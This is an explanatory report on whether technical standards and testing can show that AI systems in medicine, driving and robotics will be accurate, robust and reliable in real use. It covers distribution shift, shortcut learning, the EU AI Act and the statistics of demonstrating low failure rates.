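# Can standards show that AI will work in live operating conditions? Accuracy, robustness and reliability in medicine, driving and robotics

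## What has to be shown, and what is a standard?

A developer trains a medical imaging system on scans from a university hospital, tests it there, and gets good results. When a hospital that mostly treats military veterans or people from rural areas installs the system, the error rate rises because cases that were rare in the training data are common there. Developers frequently run into this problem, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering.

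AI systems now read scans, drive cars and move parts around factory workers, and someone has to decide beforehand whether each one is fit for the job. For older technology, such as lifts, pacemakers and car brakes, that decision relies heavily on technical standards. A standard is a document in which engineers and other interested parties agree how to build, test or grade a kind of product. Standards for AI are much newer, and it is still unclear how much a hospital, a road authority or a factory would learn from knowing that a system meets one.

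### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are right on a stated set of cases, by a stated measure. A claim that a tumour detector is 97 percent accurate means little until the maker says which scans were used to test it and whether a missed tumour counts the same as a false alarm.

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings change. These changes can be small and ordinary. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), an international standard on neural networks, gives the example of two scans of the same patient, which are never identical because the patient lies at a slightly different angle or the image processing adds noise.

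Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Its distinguishing feature is time. A 2024 draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards separates testing, which establishes whether an output matches the expected one, from reliability, which is a prediction of how long the system will keep working in real conditions.

Imagine hospital software that marks suspected lung tumours on scans. Suppose it is right on 97 of every 100 test scans, all from one make of scanner. The hospital then buys another make, the figure drops to 75, and the software also freezes about once a day. The software was accurate in the test, but it is neither robust nor reliable. Now suppose instead that it is right on 70 scans in 100 whether the scanner is old or new, the image sharp or blurred, the patient still or fidgeting, and that it freezes just as often.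 It is robust, because its accuracy holds steady across these conditions, but that accuracy is poor. Finally, suppose that it never freezes, and that for two years it returns a result within thirty seconds for every scan on the one scanner named in the purchase contract, which requires only a prompt result. This software is reliable, but it may still be wrong on four scans in ten and fail badly on any other scanner.

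The scanner could be called reliable despite its wrong readings partly because of how its contract was worded. If the contract had required correct readings, every wrong reading would have been a failure, and reliability would have included accuracy. So what counts as reliable depends a good deal on whoever writes the requirement. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has similarly complained that the definition of reliability used by NIST, the US measurement and standards agency, leaves open what performing "as required" means.

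The three properties also come apart in measurements. CSET's article summarises a Stanford study of more than 500 image models, which the researchers tried on recognising animal species, classifying cancers and sorting satellite images by land use. They scored the models on

- data like the training data,
- data that differed somewhat from it,
- spotting data that were foreign to it,
- whether the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right,
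- resistance to deliberately altered images.

Almost every change in training improved only one of these scores. The main exception was pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large general collection of data. It raised the models' overall score but slightly lowered their performance on familiar data. These were image models from a few years ago, and better pre-training may have narrowed the gaps since. Even so, a buyer who sees one good score has little reason to assume the others are good too.

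Official documents disagree about how the terms fit together. ISO/IEC 25059, the international vocabulary for the quality of AI systems, places robustness under reliability. A draft of its first edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2022), defines robustness as the degree to which a system keeps its functional correctness (roughly, its accuracy) "under any circumstances", including unfamiliar inputs, tampering and harsh surroundings. The draft second edition, CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), on which voting closed in March 2026, keeps robustness under reliability, alongside qualities such as availability and fault tolerance.

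The EU's AI Act has a different arrangement. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, makes accuracy and robustness separate duties for makers of "high-risk" systems, those whose use can endanger people's health, safety or rights. It does not mention reliability by name, but it comes close by requiring systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Article 3*, in the same edition, defines 68 terms, but not accuracy, robustness or reliability. Makers can work with either arrangement, but "any circumstances" is harder to work with because nobody can test for that.

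### Operating conditions, verification and validation

Someone therefore has to write down which circumstances count. A system's operating conditions are the circumstances in which it actually works, including the people, places, equipment, weather and workload. For the scanner, they include the patients' ages and illnesses, the make of the machine, a night-shift technician who is new to the job, and a radiologist with ninety scans still to read.

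The AI Act uses a related term, "intended purpose", for the use that the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider can therefore define the purpose narrowly and truthfully show that a scanner works within it, then find that a hospital is using the scanner on children, outside that purpose. The Act calls the predictable part of this problem "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the gap between intended and actual use remains.

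Engineers divide the work of showing that a system is fit for use into verification and validation. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose in use. For the scanner, verification might mean running the software on 5,000 stored scans to confirm that it marks 95 percent of tumours above a certain size, as its specification requires. Validation would mean finding out whether radiologists miss fewer cancers when they use it on their own patients. The software could pass the test on stored scans and still be useless in the clinic, for instance if it raised so many false alarms that the radiologists stopped looking at its marks.

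Machine learning makes this division less clear. In ordinary software, each component has a written functional specification. The National Academies explain that a learned component has a set of training examples instead. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so these examples are always an incomplete specification, and a check against them proves less than it would for ordinary code.

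Validation has a more serious problem. The National Academies committee found that the validity of learned components rests partly on assumptions that engineers cannot check before deployment. The finding applies especially to the parts of a system that should detect unfamiliar objects or detect when the system has left the conditions it was designed for. Engineers can test those parts only on unfamiliar things they have already thought of. If the committee is right, some of the evidence will be missing at release, whatever standards bodies agree on.

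The word "validation" can also mislead. In the AI Act, as in machine learning generally, "validation data" are data for evaluating and tuning a model during development. A maker who says it validated a scanner on 10,000 scans may mean only that it used those scans in this way during development.

### What a standard is, and how it gains force

EU law, as published on EUR-Lex, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Many international standards come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. Their members are national bodies, which take part through technical committees. A joint ISO and IEC committee on AI prepares ISO/IEC 25059. In Europe, CEN and Cenelec also work through national representation, while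 companies and other interested parties take part directly in ETSI, the telecommunications body.

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) lists consensus, openness, transparency and independence from special interests among the founding principles of the European standards system. There is some doubt about whether the work on AI standards meets all of them. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed the Commission on how open the drafting is, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

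Some standards are "horizontal" and cover a technology wherever it is used. IEC 61508, on the safety of electronic control systems, is the usual example. Others are "vertical" and apply to one sector, such as cars or medical devices. The National Academies see a need for both, because risk often depends on the application and the place of use.

A voluntary document gains force when a law or contract relies on it. The EU does this with harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. As CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains, the citation gives products that follow the standard a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the products meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker may prove compliance another way, but then has to build its own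 case.

A conformity assessment is the procedure a maker or an outside body uses to establish that a product meets the stated requirements. In the EU, an outside body with official authority to do this is called a "notified body".

The first harmonised standard written in support of the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management systems. Accuracy and robustness fall under Article 15, so a scanner maker who follows EN 18286 is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management, but not those for how well the scanner reads scans. There is still time to fill this gap, because the EU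 has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs type approval, which means that an authority examines a representative vehicle against binding regulations before the maker may sell vehicles of that type. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which are law despite the name, and the regulator checks afterwards. Most makers of ordinary machinery in the EU also assess their own products and sign a declaration. A claim of compliance may therefore rest on months of work by an outside examiner or on the maker's own assessment.

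### Process, test method and pass mark

The kind of standard the maker has complied with matters at least as much. A process standard sets out how an organisation should work, including who is responsible for what, which records to keep and how to handle changes. A test-method standard sets out how to measure something. A pass-mark standard sets the result a product must reach. One document can contain more than one of these.

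EN 18286 is a process standard. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is a test-method standard that covers how to choose and apply mathematical techniques for proving that a neural network is robust. These techniques can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Pass marks are familiar in machinery, where engineers grade a protective function by how often it may fail dangerously per hour.

For the imagined scanner, the process standard might require the maker to write down how it chooses test scans and to name someone in charge of the procedure. The test-method standard might describe how to count missed tumours when the patient lies at an angle. A company could follow both standards and still sell a scanner that misses 40 in every 100 tumours. Only a pass mark would prevent this, such as a rule that the scanner may miss no more than five in 100 on any make of machine the hospital owns. But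 the pass mark would be useless without an agreed method of counting and some assurance that the maker had not picked easy scans, so the process and test-method standards are still needed.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness but sets no minimum score. The accuracy figures must be declared in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. A decent argument for leaving the number out is that the Act covers systems too different for any single figure to suit them all. CSET concludes from the Stanford results that a single specification or test procedure for reliability would be a mistake, because different uses depend on different aspects of it. Competitors can probably also agree on a procedure more easily than on a number. Still, somebody has to choose the level, and if neither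 the law nor a standard sets it, the choice falls first to the maker.

### Three places where it matters

The imagined scanner belongs to diagnostic medicine, where software helps to find disease in images and other tests. A clinician usually decides how to use the output in a patient's care, and clinicians and patients differ between hospitals.

An automated driving system does all the driving while it is switched on, and nobody checks each decision before it takes effect. Its makers specify the conditions they designed it for, such as motorways by day in good weather, but even within those limits it will meet situations they never thought of.

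Collaborative robots work close to people, often without a fence. Factory surroundings can be far more predictable than a city street, and machinery engineers have long experience with devices that stop or slow a machine when someone comes near.

The people who build these systems come from professions with very different ideas of good performance. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports on a webinar about the National Academies study, chaired by the engineer George Pappas. Pappas said there that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹", or one in a billion. A system that is 97 percent accurate makes 30 million mistakes in a billion decisions.

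These figures are Pappas's illustration, not a finding of the study. The study's written finding, which contains no numbers, is that today's machine learning components are not yet good enough for safety-critical work because the statistics behind them give too little weight to rare events. The two figures also measure different things. A score on test images counts every mistake equally, whereas a safety target normally counts dangerous failures of a whole system that its backups did not prevent. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, said that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Pappas added that safety engineers restrict the conditions of use until they can reach the performance they need, while machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

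A car or robot can therefore be safe even if its vision component is right only 97 percent of the time. The National Academies committee assumes that such components will never be perfect, and asks designers to compensate by adding second sensors and fallback strategies, and by making the system slow down when its uncertainty is high. The rate at which the component and all these safeguards fail together has to reach the very low figure. In medicine, the fair comparison is with the care that patients would otherwise get, because no radiologist comes anywhere near one error in a billion.

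## Why does accuracy in tests not carry over to live use?

A score of 97 percent on test images is an average over one collection of images. Developers usually set aside part of their data at random, train the model on the rest, and count how often it is right on the part they set aside. In the usual notation, the data come from a probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a scan, and y is the right answer, such as "tumour". The score estimates how often the model is right on pairs drawn from P. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) notes that a low test error certifies performance only on new samples from P. A hospital that installs the software has its own distribution, which is not the one the test scans were drawn from.

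Even for P itself, average accuracy can hide consistent failure on a small group of patients. If 3 percent of patients have only one lung, software that is wrong about all of them can still be 97 percent accurate.

### Three kinds of shift

Researchers sort distribution shifts by which part of P has changed.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relation between input and answer, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a new make of scanner might produce grainier images, though the correct diagnosis for any particular image would not change. A perfect model would cope with this, but real models learn the relation only for the sort of image they were trained on and may be badly wrong on others.

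In a label shift, the frequency of an outcome, P(y), changes, while the way scans of ill or healthy patients look, P(x | y), stays the same. This happens when software moves from a cancer centre, where many patients have tumours, to a screening programme, where few do.

Concept drift changes P(y | x), the probability of answer y given input x, so the same input now needs a different answer. Hazy patches on a lung scan that would have suggested another illness in 2019 often meant Covid-19 in 2020.

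Real changes tend to mix these types of shift. The National Academies committee instead sorts shifts by cause. One cause that matters for cars and robots is training on simulated scenes, which differ from real ones. Engineers often use simulation because real examples of rare dangers are hard to collect.

Label shift is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of healthy ones (its specificity). In a specialist clinic where 20 percent of patients are ill, testing 1,000 patients would correctly flag 180 of the 200 who are ill and wrongly flag 80 of the 800 who are healthy. The chance that a flagged patient is ill, called the positive predictive value, is therefore 180 out of 260, or 69 percent.

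Now a screening programme uses the same test on the general public, where 1 percent are ill. Out of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and the test flags 9 of them, but it also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 flagged people are ill, or about 8 percent. For any share p of ill patients, the formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

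The test correctly classifies 90 percent of people in both places. But about two in three of the people it flags at the clinic are ill, compared with one in 12 in the screening programme. Negative results are more reliable in the screening programme, where only one in 892 of the people the test clears is ill, compared with about one in 37 at the clinic.

Anyone who knows the new share of ill patients can do this calculation in advance, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may not. For example, people who come for screening tend to have smaller, earlier-stage tumours than people already referred to a specialist, and smaller tumours are harder to find.

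### Shortcuts

A model can also score well by relying on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. Researchers call this shortcut learning and the misleading link a spurious correlation. The National Academies study mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) recounts the case of a network that relied heavily on surgical ink to diagnose skin lesions, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. A test on held-out photographs from the same source would not expose the problem, since those photographs have ink in them too.

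A doctor's ink mark by a skin lesion carries real information, because the doctor may have felt the lesion or known the patient's history, and neither is in the photograph. A model that uses the ink can therefore score higher in tests than one that uses only the skin. A developer who picks the highest score will then pick the wrong model for live use, where the software is supposed to help a doctor reach a judgement and there is no ink yet.

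### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues argue that many failures have another cause, underspecification, which can occur without such a conflict between the test and the real task. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. A good model may be among them, but the developer can't use the test to identify it.

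The paper illustrates this with a textbook model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so data from the first weeks can be used to estimate that rate but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.3 if β is 1.3 and D is 1, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But the one-day illness peaks with about 3 percent of the population infected at once, and the ten-day illness with about 40 percent. A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, which leaves far more room for this kind of ambiguity.

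To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. On the ordinary test, the 50 models scored almost the same, at 75.9 percent give or take 0.1. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent, and the models' scores varied about twenty times as much as on the ordinary test. A model's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on these images.

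They repeated the exercise with ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. Two versions had almost the same calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual rates of disease) on the four types of camera used in training, but their calibration clearly differed on a fifth type that was not used in training. Performance across the ten versions also varied more on the fifth type, by more than chance would readily explain, although the researchers had only 287 images from it. A similar experiment on skin disease was less convincing because the differences between models looked systematic for only one of the four skin types they checked.

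If current products behave in the same way, test evidence applies only to the trained network that was tested. A maker who retrains a scanner's software with the same code and data would still have to repeat the stress tests, even if the new version gets the same score.

### How much accuracy goes missing?

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) was an influential early attempt to measure how much accuracy models lose on realistic data. Its ten datasets test models on new hospitals, countries, cameras or users, or on how well they do for each of several groups of people. A tumour detector was right on 93.2 percent of tissue images from familiar hospitals but only 70.3 percent of those from a new one. A classifier for toxic online comments scored 92.2 percent on average but 56.0 percent on the demographic group it handled worst. Code completion accuracy fell much less, from 75.4 to 67.9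 percent, on new software projects. Training methods designed to resist distribution shift mostly did no better than ordinary training.

These losses are probably larger than usual, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with big drops in accuracy. They left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including one in which a system had to recognise objects seen from a car in new locations.

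It is also hard to choose a baseline for measuring the drop. If a new hospital's slides are harder to read, accuracy will be lower there even for a model trained on them. The researchers checked for this where they had enough data by training a model on a mixture of old and new sources. That model did well on the new cases, so their difficulty did not explain the drop. The tumour figures, however, come from a simpler comparison without this check.

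### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that a model's accuracy on the ordinary test often predicts its accuracy on shifted data. In experiments with more than 3,000 models, they plotted one against the other on rescaled axes, and for many shifts the points fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation between models on a remake of a popular image test, and 98.4 percent on satellite photographs from later years. Old and new kinds of model mostly fell on the same line.

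The rescaling uses Φ⁻¹, a function that turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The line then has the form

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the ordinary test) + b

In a simplified theoretical version, Miller and colleagues showed that b is close to zero and that a depends on how much the shift weakens the useful signal compared with the noise. If a is 0.7, a value they used in a simulation, a model with 95 percent accuracy on the ordinary test would drop to about 87 percent, and one with 99 percent to about 95 percent. The better model stays better, so in this case a buyer who has only ordinary test scores would do well to choose the model with the highest score.

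The theory holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the model happened to learn. That condition fails when a shortcut stops working, because the change affects a feature the model relies on.

The tissue slides from WILDS were one of the exceptions, which is a concern for medicine. Models that were 95 percent accurate at the familiar hospitals had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent.

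Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues later argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that the linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data depends heavily on the choice of tests. They worked out what kind of shift reveals that a model relies on shortcuts, and showed that the relationship disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed it, so a good result on one of them is weak evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts.

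*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pooling different cases can produce a linear relationship between models' accuracy on test data and their accuracy on data from new conditions. The paper found coherent groups of cases within widely used benchmarks for which this relationship broke down. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break the relationship.

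How often this happens outside research is still unclear. The pooling study searched for groups where the line fails, so it shows that such groups exist, but not that a given hospital's patients will resemble one. A hospital can check whether the line holds for its own patients only if it has its own scans with known correct answers. Some methods are designed to estimate accuracy on new data without those answers, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared them and found that they fail on groups shaped by strong spurious correlations, where a buyer would most want a warning.

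### Do large pretrained models close the gap?

Many of these results come from networks that are small by today's standards. Newer models are usually pre-trained, often on a large part of the web, so we might reasonably expect fewer live inputs to be unlike their training data.

Models trained on images from the web do handle many shifts better, but some of the apparent progress comes from outdated tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that blurred and noisy pictures were a fair test of robustness when models were trained on tidy image collections. The web is full of such pictures, so models trained on it have already been exposed to them. *LAION-C* therefore tests models on six new distortions that are too strange to be common online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. The 58 models tested had much lower average accuracy than on the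 older test, and their scores differed far more from one another.

Even so, the best models matched or beat the best of the 19 people who took the test in a laboratory, whereas people had done better than models in earlier comparisons. This shows robustness to strange-looking images, but the distortions are covariate shifts by design, so the result has little bearing on label shift or concept drift.

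For data in tables, such as credit records, the remaining gap can be small. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that models pretrained on many tables predicted less well after a shift in the data, whatever kind of tables they were pretrained on. Models pretrained on real tables had the largest average drop, about 0.02 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Across tasks, the drop was largest for one on lead in children, where the shift was socioeconomic, and smallest for one on voting, where the shift was geographic.

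Shortcuts are harder to remove. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes an attempt to do so in two open models that handle images and text, by training them on more examples in which a familiar cue misleads. The models got better at handling kinds of misleading cue they had not trained on, but worse at ordinary images, where the cue helps. Olawale Salaudeen, who led both 2025 studies that bear his name, complains in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* that people in the field tend to assume training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

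In the Stanford study that CSET summarises, pre-training raised the combined reliability score by over 10 percent, and pre-training on images paired with text worked best. Adding slightly edited copies of the training images helped the models handle data that differed a little from the training data, but it did not clearly improve their confidence estimates or their ability to spot data unlike the training data. CSET infers that unmeasured qualities, including real-world performance, might not improve when the measured ones do.

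### Being right every time

The latest general-purpose models can also fail when a question has barely changed, or has not changed at all. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of them 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers used the repeated answers to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each. For the same five models, this averaged 86 percent. Kelly and colleagues call this reliability, meaning consistently correct answers rather than freedom from failure over a period of time.

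The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 percent of the time on one try. If its mistakes had been random, it would have answered the same question correctly 16 times in a row only about 70 percent of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It did so 92.4 percent of the time because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A test that asks each question once will miss many of these intermittent failures.

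Small changes in wording or layout also affected results. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused little trouble. Errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped a lot with text and symbols but very little with vision. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, cutting the reasoning effort from high to low reduced the whole-family score by 42 points in mathematical tasks and by 3 points in visual ones.

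These failure rates do not apply to everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People working without tools were right 91 percent of the time on the original question in each family, lower than the best models' single-try scores on the full set. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent.

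## How much testing would prove a low failure rate?

Longer tests catch failures that short ones miss, and statisticians can calculate how long a test must be to rule out a given failure rate. The calculation is simplest when the test produces no failures.

Let p be the chance that a system fails on one trial, which could be a scan, an hour of work or a mile of driving. If the trials are independent, meaning that a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95 percent confidence, the tester chooses n so that a system with failure rate p would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean run:

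(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and the formula becomes

n ≈ ln(1/0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

Showing that a system fails no more than once in a thousand trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The 95 percent describes how often the test catches bad systems, not how likely a system with a clean run is to have a failure rate below p. Suppose a company tests 100 systems, all with failure rates slightly above p. About five of them will pass, and all five will still have failure rates above p.

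To show that the imagined scanner finds at least 99 percent of tumours, its maker would have to test it on 299 tumours and detect every one. Healthy patients don't count towards that total, so in a screening programme where 1 percent of people have a tumour, the hospital would have to scan about 30,000 people. A test that allows one miss needs 473 tumours.

For a protective device on a robot, the target might be one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is within the range engineers use to grade such devices. Testing for that rate would take about 3 million hours, which is 342 years on one machine or 3.4 years on a hundred.

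The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars. It starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they were no worse, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The US rate for 2024 was 1.20, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other staff of the self-driving car company Waymo. At that rate, the required distance falls to about 250 million miles.

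### Better than people by a stated margin

Most makers would like to show that their cars are safer than human drivers, and they can't count on a test without deaths. Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet whose true death rate is 20 percent below the human one. If H is the human rate and λ the fleet's, the distance needed is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. The required distance is 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Over that distance, the test has to distinguish about 99 deaths in the fleet from the 124 expected at the human rate.

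The study also includes a figure of 5 billion miles, which leaves out the 0.842. A test of that length would have only an even chance of detecting the improvement, so 11 billion is the better figure for planning. For a fleet only 5 percent safer than human drivers, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles.

Less serious events are much easier to test for, because they happen more often:

| Miles needed, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
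|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than people's, if none occurs in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To show a rate 20 percent lower, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. They thought even these figures were optimistic, because the calculation treats the rate for human drivers as known and fixed. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many crashes and injuries go unreported. A company with a large commercial fleet can eventually drive hundreds of millions of miles, but the public is exposed to the risk while it does so.

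### Software that almost never fails

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before developers of self-driving cars did. The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. That figure is for a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

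In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing this kind of standard would require. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

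Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement, a technique called reliability growth modelling. They applied it to a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent as programmers fixed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate once programmers had fixed 23 bugs, but the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because programmers find and remove the bugs that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause any. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

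Systems that receive few inputs in service but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system handling one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Medical software can process stored scans much faster than a hospital produces them, but testers need a confirmed diagnosis for each scan to check the software's answer.

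Another idea is to have separate teams write two versions of the software, so that one can cover for the other. If each version failed on one input in 100,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail on only one in ten billion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one version makes a failure in the other more likely. Experiments had found that multiple versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. To measure how often two versions fail together, engineers would have to test the combined system, which brings back the original problem. Backup sensors in a car may have the same weakness, for instance if fog affects several of them at once.

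Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what someone with no prior opinion of a program should conclude from a test without failures. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t / (t + s). A program therefore needs a billion hours of failure-free testing to justify even odds that it will last another billion. A good development process gives only limited assurance. If a company's method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems out of ten, similar reasoning gives a probability of 11/12, about 92 percent, that the next one will be ultra-reliable.

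People have since cited the paper as setting a fixed limit on the failure rate that anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny having set one. They say the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for. They add that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but that the simulator and the method of checking answers may not be trustworthy.

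*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the standard on electronic control systems, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The standard also recommends stricter software development practices where the consequences of failure are worse. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still did not agree on what following those practices shows about the reliability of the finished system.

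### Starting from a belief

The failure-free formula leaves out everything an assessor already knows about a car, so it requires the same 275 million miles from one with a carefully verified emergency stopping system as from a home-built car.

Bayesian statistics can use such knowledge. Before testing, the assessor sets a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the results. But hardly anyone has grounds for an opinion that detailed. If the test produces few or no failures, the details the assessor made up can largely determine the answer.

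Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference that requires much less from the assessor. In their main example, she makes only two statements. She is 90 percent sure that the car's death rate is at most 1.09 per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate. She is also certain that the rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because even a perfect driving system can't prevent every burst tyre.

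Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim under test, here that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst-case prior needs only two possible failure rates. When there have been no deaths, it puts the 90 percent on the highest rate that meets the assessor's goal and the other 10 percent on a rate barely above the human one. That second rate is harder to rule out than a much higher one, which would probably have caused a death already.

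Write θ for the assessor's initial confidence, ε for the goal and p for the human rate. After n miles without a death, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With θ at 0.9, this reaches 95 percent after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. The mileage is this low because the assessor starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the car, and the driving only has to roughly double them to reach 19 to 1. If she had started with 10 percent confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, the driving would have to multiply them by 171, which would take 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure.

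If one death occurs during testing, the formula requires about 1.56 billion miles for the same claim and the same 90 percent belief, more than 22 times as many as before. The worst-case prior now puts that 90 percent on the lowest possible rate, which the assessor set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A car that safe would almost never cause a death in testing, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. If the assessor had set the lowest rate at 10⁻¹², the distance would be about 920 million miles.

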